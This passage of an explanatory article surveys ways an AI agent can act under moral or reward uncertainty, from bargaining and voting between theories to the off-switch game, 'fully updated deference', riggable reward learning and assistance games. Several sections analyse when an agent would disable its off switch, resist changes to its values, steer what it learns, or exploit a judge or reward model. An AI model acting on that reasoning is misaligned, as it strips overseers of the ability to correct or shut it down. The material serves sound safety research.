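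Forbidding lotteries can also lead to fanaticism. In the earlier example, R4 had a credence of 0.001 and scored C at 10,000 and everything else at 0. If the fallback is doing nothing, A, B and D each have a product of 0, because R4 scores them no higher than the fallback. The agent therefore picks C, and would even if R4 scored it at 1. Allowing lotteries cuts the chance of C to about 0.2%.

The fallback also affects Gustafsson's sequential objection. When the fallback is the anti-utopia point, the agent in that example gambles 60% of the time after each new argument and still does worse on both theories than if it played safe. The agent always plays safe when the fallback is 0.

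In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They softened this view in the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), where they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Dividing resources by credence

Some philosophers start from the intuition that James should split his money. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposed giving each theory a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) developed this into "Moral Marketplace Theory", in which each theory's representative owns a share and may spend it alone or trade with the others.

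Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If the theories share a scale, a dollar for deworming averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens averages 2.6. Under MEC, Jane therefore gives everything to deworming. Under the marketplace theory, the representatives have nothing to trade, and Jane divides her money 60 to 40.

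Trade matters when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn equally between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If each representative spends half the money, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Preventing malaria has some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on bed nets.

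In this model, the disagreement point is what the representatives would do with their own shares. Credence therefore affects the bargain through the size of each share, and Kaczmarek and colleagues don't also use it as an exponent in Nash's formula. The approach makes morality less demanding. Someone with 10% credence in Singer's view of giving may donate a tenth of their spare money and spend the rest on themselves, if their other theory permits it.

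An agent can't divide every choice this way. In another example, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and someone gives equal credence to two views of how much canaries matter.

| Action | Canaries count as much as giraffes | Canaries count a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| Save all the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save all the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
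| Block both shafts partly | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each representative a lottery ticket for control of the decision. If the representatives make no deal, their expected scores are 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so they agree to that. MEC would save the canaries, because that option averages 12.5 and blocking neither shaft averages 12.

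Sometimes the representatives can't agree, as when a person has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. Under one version of the theory, the person then follows the result of a lottery, which gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under the other version, the person takes whichever option is most likely to win the lottery. In the four-option example, that option is A, the same result as under the parliament and My Favourite Theory.

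Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the small-worlds problem by saying that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should let two die and reduce extinction risk. This is a sensible answer for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on mental capacity. A machine that could plan ten decisions at once might have to act differently from one that could plan only two, even if both had the same credences and values.

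### Voting in trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting methods for reinforcement learning and tested them on small grids based on the trolley problem. Both are designed to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores.

**Nash voting** gives each theory the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, a theory can cast votes from its budget for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. A separate learning program for each theory learns how best to cast its votes. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory can do better by changing its voting strategy alone. Nash voting differs from the Nash bargain.

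**Variance-SARSA**, which rules out tactical voting by theories, estimates each theory's expected future score for every action, assuming the agent keeps following the compromise policy. It then rescales these scores to equal variance and adds them up, weighted by credence. Because the variance is averaged over all the states the agent meets, a theory can still have more influence in states where it has more at stake.

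In the classic trolley problem, the agent can let the trolley hit X people or switch it to a track where it will hit one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is hurt, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, each theory spent its whole voting budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won, even if X was very large. When each episode contained two trolley problems, theories sometimes saved votes for the higher-stakes problem. Under Variance-SARSA, the chosen action depended on X even with one problem per episode.

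A second grid added a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Switch to a track with two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose the switch, though it occasionally did when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they faced, which made tactical voting harder. Variance-SARSA chose the switch when the credences were fairly close. For example, if X is 10, the credences are equal and the variance is calculated from this decision alone, the rescaled averages are −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for switching and −0.21 for doing nothing.

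Variance-SARSA failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. The action scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so an agent following either theory would never choose it. But it increased the variance of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological scores, which shrank the rescaled difference between hitting one person and hitting X people. In many cases the agent changed from switching the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected.

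| Desired property | Nash voting | Variance-SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to higher stakes | Not in a single decision | Yes |
| Can choose a compromise | Rarely, and only with unknown opponents | Yes |
| Never picks an action that every theory ranks below another | Probably fails | Yes, once training settles |
| Ignores options nobody would choose | Passed the doomsday test | No |
| Trains reliably | Often unstable | Settled in these tests, but not guaranteed |

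Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no voting rule can always have both the third and fourth properties in the table unless it uses chance or a dictator. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore suggest choosing a method to suit the task. They also worry that under Nash voting a theory might learn to create emergencies that make other theories use up their votes, but they did not test this.

### One true objective or many people?

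Ecoffet and Lehman, like Szabo and Modgil, describe a theory's credence as its share of supporters, in their case within an imagined electorate. They suggest that a designer might set credences by surveying people. But the probability that an objective is right is a different quantity from the share of people who hold it, even when both are 60%.

Uncertainty about which answer is better and conflict between people's preferences respond differently to evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer X to answer Y. If one answer really is better, both were equally likely to be the better one beforehand, and each rater independently identifies it 60% of the time, then the odds in favour of X are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so the credence that X is better should be about 99.97%. If the raters just want different things, 40% of them still want Y, and asking another thousand people won't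 change that.

The losses also differ. Suppose the agent chooses D in the four-option example. If only one of R1 to R3 is right, D is worth either 7 or 2, and the scores under the other two objectives are hypothetical. If R1 to R3 are instead the wishes of three groups of people, each group gets its own score. The third group gets 2 when it could have had 30, and it may reasonably complain that the others ignored it.

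Kaczmarek and colleagues say that a good response to moral uncertainty should find the best compromise between theories, which they compare to a compromise between people. Fairness is a good reason to accept a lower average when compromising between people, but compromising between hypotheses needs a different reason, such as the lack of a common scale or distrust of the credences. Real people may also lie about their preferences to get a better deal, so a designer can't simply assume honesty or ignorance the way the moral parliament does.

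Some systems mix the two problems. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several language models' scores for 42,501 moral dilemmas from Reddit under five ethical theories. The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden "true" label under each theory, and it gives more weight to models it estimates to be more reliable. Yet Yuan and colleagues also say that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. If a model's scores differ because they reflect a defensible moral view, the method can treat the model as unreliable and then retrain it towards the consensus.

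### Bargaining between reward models

Developers often train a language model on several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The developer wants both, so these are usually not rival guesses about one true reward. The mathematics of bargaining can still help to combine them.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) combines non-negative rewards r₁, r₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … using

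(Σ wᵢ rᵢ^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the weighted Nash product with a fallback of 0, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward. With the credences as weights, the agent in the four-option example picks B when p is between about 0.29 and 1, D when p is between about −3.9 and 0.29, and C below that. The paper also shows how to build the combined policy from policies already trained for each reward, with almost no further computation.

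Only the product is unaffected by a change in one reward's units. It still needs a meaningful zero, which learned scores lack, so a developer could use the starting model's average score on each reward as the zero, or fallback. The bargain would then be limited to policies that do at least as well as the starting model on every reward.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) finds the fallback by training. The objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, which serves as the fallback, and the method then maximises the product of their improvements over it. This avoids choosing a fallback by hand, but an objective that does well in the competition starts the bargain in a stronger position.

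A method called Nash-MTL bargains over each training step instead. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a version for language models. It calculates the direction in which each reward would push the model, then looks for weights such that

weight of a reward × improvement in that reward from the combined step ≈ 1

A reward that improves easily therefore gets a low weight, as an objective with a large gain did in the four-option bargain. Multiplying a reward by 10 cuts its weight to a tenth and leaves the step unchanged, unless the weight hits one of the limits the method sets for numerical stability.

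Some evidence suggests that products work well in practice. *GTAlign* (2025) trained language models with four different rewards: the user's welfare, the model's welfare, a linear combination of the two, and a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies powers of them. The Cobb–Douglas reward gave the highest combined welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. It also beat the alternatives in most tests of whether one party could gain without the other losing. But these results support the product only if the two welfare scores measure something worth balancing.

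Other methods choose an answer by voting, without first reducing preferences to one score. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws several answers from a language model and estimates how often people would prefer each answer to each of the others. It uses these probabilities as the payoffs in a game where two players each pick an answer, and finds the equilibrium by linear programming. The equilibrium is a lottery over the answers, and people would prefer no single answer to the lottery's pick more than half the time.

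Such a lottery can handle the cycle that was a problem for My Favourite Option. In that cycle, A beat B with probability 0.7, B beat C with probability 0.7, and C beat A with probability 0.6. The equilibrium lottery picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, whereas a single reward score would have to rank one of them first.

When people vote on answers generated by a language model, many of the options can be near-copies of each other, which is rare in elections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a learned reward can change with the number of copies in the sample, even if people's preferences stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula is unaffected by copies of a theory, but that doesn't protect a reward model from copies of an answer. A developer has to group the near-copies before collecting comparisons, or use a voting rule whose result doesn't depend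 on how many there are.

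## What changes when the agent can learn more before it acts?

Averaging the candidate rewards determines which option an agent should pick if it must choose now, but not whether it should learn more first. In the four-option example, B averages 8.6, while an agent that knew the true objective would average 13.1. Learning the objective first therefore raises the average reward by 4.5, so the agent should be willing to give up any smaller amount of reward to learn it.

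### What an answer is worth

Partial answers are worth less than complete ones. Learning only whether R3 is right is worth 3, because the agent would pick B if it is and D if it isn't. Learning only whether R2 is right is worth 1.5, even though R2 is more probable than R3. A question is valuable only if its answer could change the agent's choice, and it is more valuable when that change matters more.

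The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the theorem as follows, where E stands for each thing the agent might learn:

Σ P(E) × (best average value given E) ≥ best average value now

The theorem holds because an agent that learns something can always ignore it and choose as it would have before. But the theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will update its credences by Bayes' rule.

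Agents that follow other rules value the same answer differently. An agent that treats its MAP reward as certain expects to hear "R1" and to pick A anyway, so the answer is worth nothing to it. For a maximin agent, the answer raises the guaranteed score from 3 to 7, or from 6.24 to 7 if the agent can use lotteries. Without lotteries, it would give up as much as 4 points for the answer even if R1 had a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, while an averaging agent would give up at most 0.37.

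Neth points out that some cautious agents should refuse even free information. Suppose an agent can take 4 points for certain or bet on a fair coin that pays 10 for heads and 0 for tails, whichever of two objectives is right. It has no idea how to divide its credence between the objectives, so it considers every possible division and picks the option whose lowest average is highest. It takes the bet, which averages 5 under every division. Now someone offers to reveal whether the coin "matches" the objective, meaning heads with the first or tails with the second. If they match, the chance of heads equals the credence in the first objective, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest average drops to 0, so the agent takes the 4 points. The same happens if they don't match. The agent therefore expects 4 points if it accepts the information and 5 if it refuses.

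### Assistance games and the off switch

Often the best source of information about the objective is the person the agent works for. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents the human's goal. The human knows θ, while the assistant starts with a probability distribution over it and learns from what the human does. This setup is also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

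The assistant's score depends on the goal itself, not on the human's approval, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the human into approving bad work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same deception could earn it a high reward.

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which pays U, or switch itself off, which pays 0. It can also propose the action and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting pays U or 0, whichever is higher. The robot's gain from waiting is

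E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's gain from letting the human decide whether to switch it off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of information, since the human's decision reveals whether U, the action's utility, is above zero. An off switch therefore violates the linearity proof's assumption that the agent will learn nothing more.

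Neth illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain from asking drops from 8 to 0.5.

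### When people make mistakes

A gain that small disappears if Alice's answers are slightly unreliable. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Deferring to her is then worth 40.5 − 41ε when the range is −10 to 90, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. In the less certain case, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should still ask her unless ε is above about 31%.

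Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's decision depends more strongly on U (π′ is the slope of π). The second is the loss from being overruled at random. A "correction" here means that the human does the opposite of what the robot would have guessed was best.

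In another model, the human errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U to her with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), so a larger τ means more mistakes. At τ = 1, she allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. For this model, the formula reduces to the rule that the robot should wait if τ is below σ²/(2|μ|). The table gives the gain from waiting when μ is 1.

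| Robot's uncertainty, σ | Gain, human never errs | Gain, τ = 1 | Waiting pays if τ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 | 0.125 |

If the robot's uncertainty is halved, it should tolerate only a quarter as much human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a model where the robot first learns from the human's stated preferences. In that model, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational.

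Overruling the human is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. A designer also can't make every robot safe by making it very unsure of its objective. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

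*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The machine always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one.

Neth also distinguishes between listening and deferring. If Alice's error rate is 2% and Rob is in the more confident case, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book even after a "no", when booking still has an average value of about 2.8. Good's theorem holds here, but it guarantees only that Rob has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer.

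### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is also limited because the robot can learn only from the human's use of the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If Rob could work out Alice's wishes perfectly from her past bookings, doing so would be worth 40.5, more than deferring to an Alice who sometimes answers wrongly.

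Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made this objection, which he calls "fully updated deference", to assistance games in general. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Suppose an agent has n equally likely candidate objectives, and the best outcome under each is worthless under the others. If it has to guess, it can expect 1/n of the best possible value. People who know what they want might achieve more than that by themselves, even if they are much less capable, so the agent should let them switch it off and take over. But it could do better by staying on, learning which objective is right and then pursuing it. Once it has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, it will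 act on the average of the remaining candidates, like an agent with a fixed reward, and have no more reason to let people switch it off. An agent that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself now.

Defenders of assistance games have replied that this isn't a strong argument against giving machines uncertainty about their objectives. If the right objective is among the candidates and the agent reasons well, it will resist being switched off only when staying on is better by people's own standards. It does harm only if its beliefs are wrong. The objection then reduces to the risks that the designer has left out the right objective and that developers will find machines with accurate beliefs harder to build, or less competitive, than machines that simply get things done.

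Russell similarly replies to Yudkowsky that an agent could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a prior probability of zero. He also thinks a slightly wrong final objective would be tolerable. If it gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the agent's help.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can get so close to human values. On this view, if an agent used any learning rule that people currently know how to write, its average reward would still be far from human values after it had gathered all the evidence worth gathering, and maximising that average would destroy everything people care about. Yudkowsky grants that people could safely leave a machine with a correct rule in charge. But the machine wouldn't let them edit the rule, so they would need to get it right beforehand.

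Both sides therefore accept that learning cannot correct an agent whose candidate objectives are all badly wrong, and that an agent sure of a fixed objective won't want to be switched off. They disagree about how likely designers are to build either kind of agent. The blog post also identifies the main issue as whether the agent's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that it can never correct.

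In the four-option example, the list of candidate objectives matters more than how uncertain the agent is among them. All three candidates score B at 2 or more and being switched off at 0. The agent is very unsure which is right, but it gains nothing by proposing B and waiting, because no candidate gives a rational person a reason to refuse. Suppose the true objective is missing from the list and scores B at −1,000. If someone tries to switch the agent off, it can explain this only as a mistake. If it had given that objective even 1% credence, carrying out B at once would average about −1.5, while proposing it to a rational person would average about 8.5. Neth concludes that designers who cannot specify the right reward may find it just as hard to specify the right prior.

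### Steering the lesson towards an easier objective

A badly designed agent may also avoid learning, or try to control what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point under the objective that values it. It can also ask which objective is right before it acts.

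| How the agent scores the choice | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By the objective it would hold after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its present half-and-half objective | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the objective it would hold, already knowing the answer would be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

The first row shows the ordinary value of information. If the agent asks, it is equally likely to learn that it should make one cake or that it should cause three deaths, so it scores 2 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which has a 50% chance of being what it should do, so it scores 1.5 on average.

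In the second row, the agent judges its future actions by its current values. A cake counts for only half a point even if the agent has just learned that cakes are all that matter. This gives the agent a reason to resist any change to its values. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing, because a small change to the formula is enough to cause it.

The third row shows a subtler failure. The agent has worked out that people would answer "cake", but its credences will stay at half and half unless it asks. It therefore chooses not to ask and causes three deaths. If the choice were between three cakes and one death, cakes would be the easier objective, and the agent would be eager to ask and would even give up some reward to do so.

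An ordinary Bayesian could not exploit its own learning in this way, because it would already believe whatever it was sure that it was going to learn. Armstrong first proposes that no action should change the agent's expected credence in any objective. This turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier, but expects someone to announce that "the right objective is the harder one". Its average credence in each would stay at 50%, yet hearing the announcement would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h and every action a:

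E[P(objective u is right | h, a)] = P(objective u is right | h)

The agent's credences can still change a great deal as it learns, but it cannot choose the direction of the change, even in cases where some particular fact holds.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function it ends up with. In one simulation, a child learned from its parents whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and lost 0.1 for each step it took. When both parents would have said "doctor", the child avoided them and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own objective, which weighted the two careers equally, but −0.1 by the correct objective. An agent that couldn't influence the objective went for the doctor's stethoscope and scored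 0.9.

An agent with a riggable learning process may even accept a sure loss under every objective. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother even if asking her lowers its reward by one point whichever career is right, because it expects a reward of 9 from asking her and 1 from asking him. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to such a loss under some relabelling of its rewards.

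The safest process is "uninfluenceable": facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, and the agent can only discover them. For example, a designer could tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a note, but that would not be evidence of what the person would have written. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a robot that hands out adult wristbands at a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to people who wear them. Left alone, the robot gives everyone a wristband, so they tie the reward for each sale to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards.

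Making a learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with the hope that people can correct a machine while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify during operation will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

In an earlier paper, Armstrong instead proposes compensating the agent for any change of objective. If the agent expects 3 points under its old objective and 1 under the new one, it receives a constant 2 points when it switches. It then has no reason to block or cause the change. But it also has no reason to protect what it will value later, so it would sacrifice all of that for a tiny gain now.

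### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

How a robot interprets people's actions can decide whether they are able to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it to go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. If it starts with credence b in the first shape and sees a block go at the side, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

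b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build the second shape. If it starts with more than two-thirds credence in the wrong shape, the person can do nothing at that point to stop it. Greater confidence in the person's skill doesn't help either, because a perfect builder of the second shape might also have put the block at the side.

The robot does better if it assumes the person chose the move with the robot's reaction in mind. For a limited class of games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step, whatever the robot believed at first. Earlier researchers worried that such robots would misread people who weren't trying to teach them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that these robots still respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

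Larger games are hard to solve because the human and the assistant must find strategies that fit together. With ten possible goals and five actions each, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for games that the human and assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

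The 63% is a guarantee for the hardest cases, so typical results may be much better. But it requires both the human and the assistant to follow prescribed learning algorithms, and the assistant to see the true reward after every round, and few real users could meet either condition.

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees so they could work on a larger problem. In their Minecraft game, the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design in advance, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because guesses about an unknown house tend to be wrong. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the house and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, it built about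 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. These results are good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a very broad distribution over objectives. The experiment doesn't test fully updated deference, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and the scoring rule was always right.

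In one attempt to improve the standard method, they rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. This made it slightly more active, but they warn that it might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but also to exploit the judge's mistakes, as language models already do with reward models.
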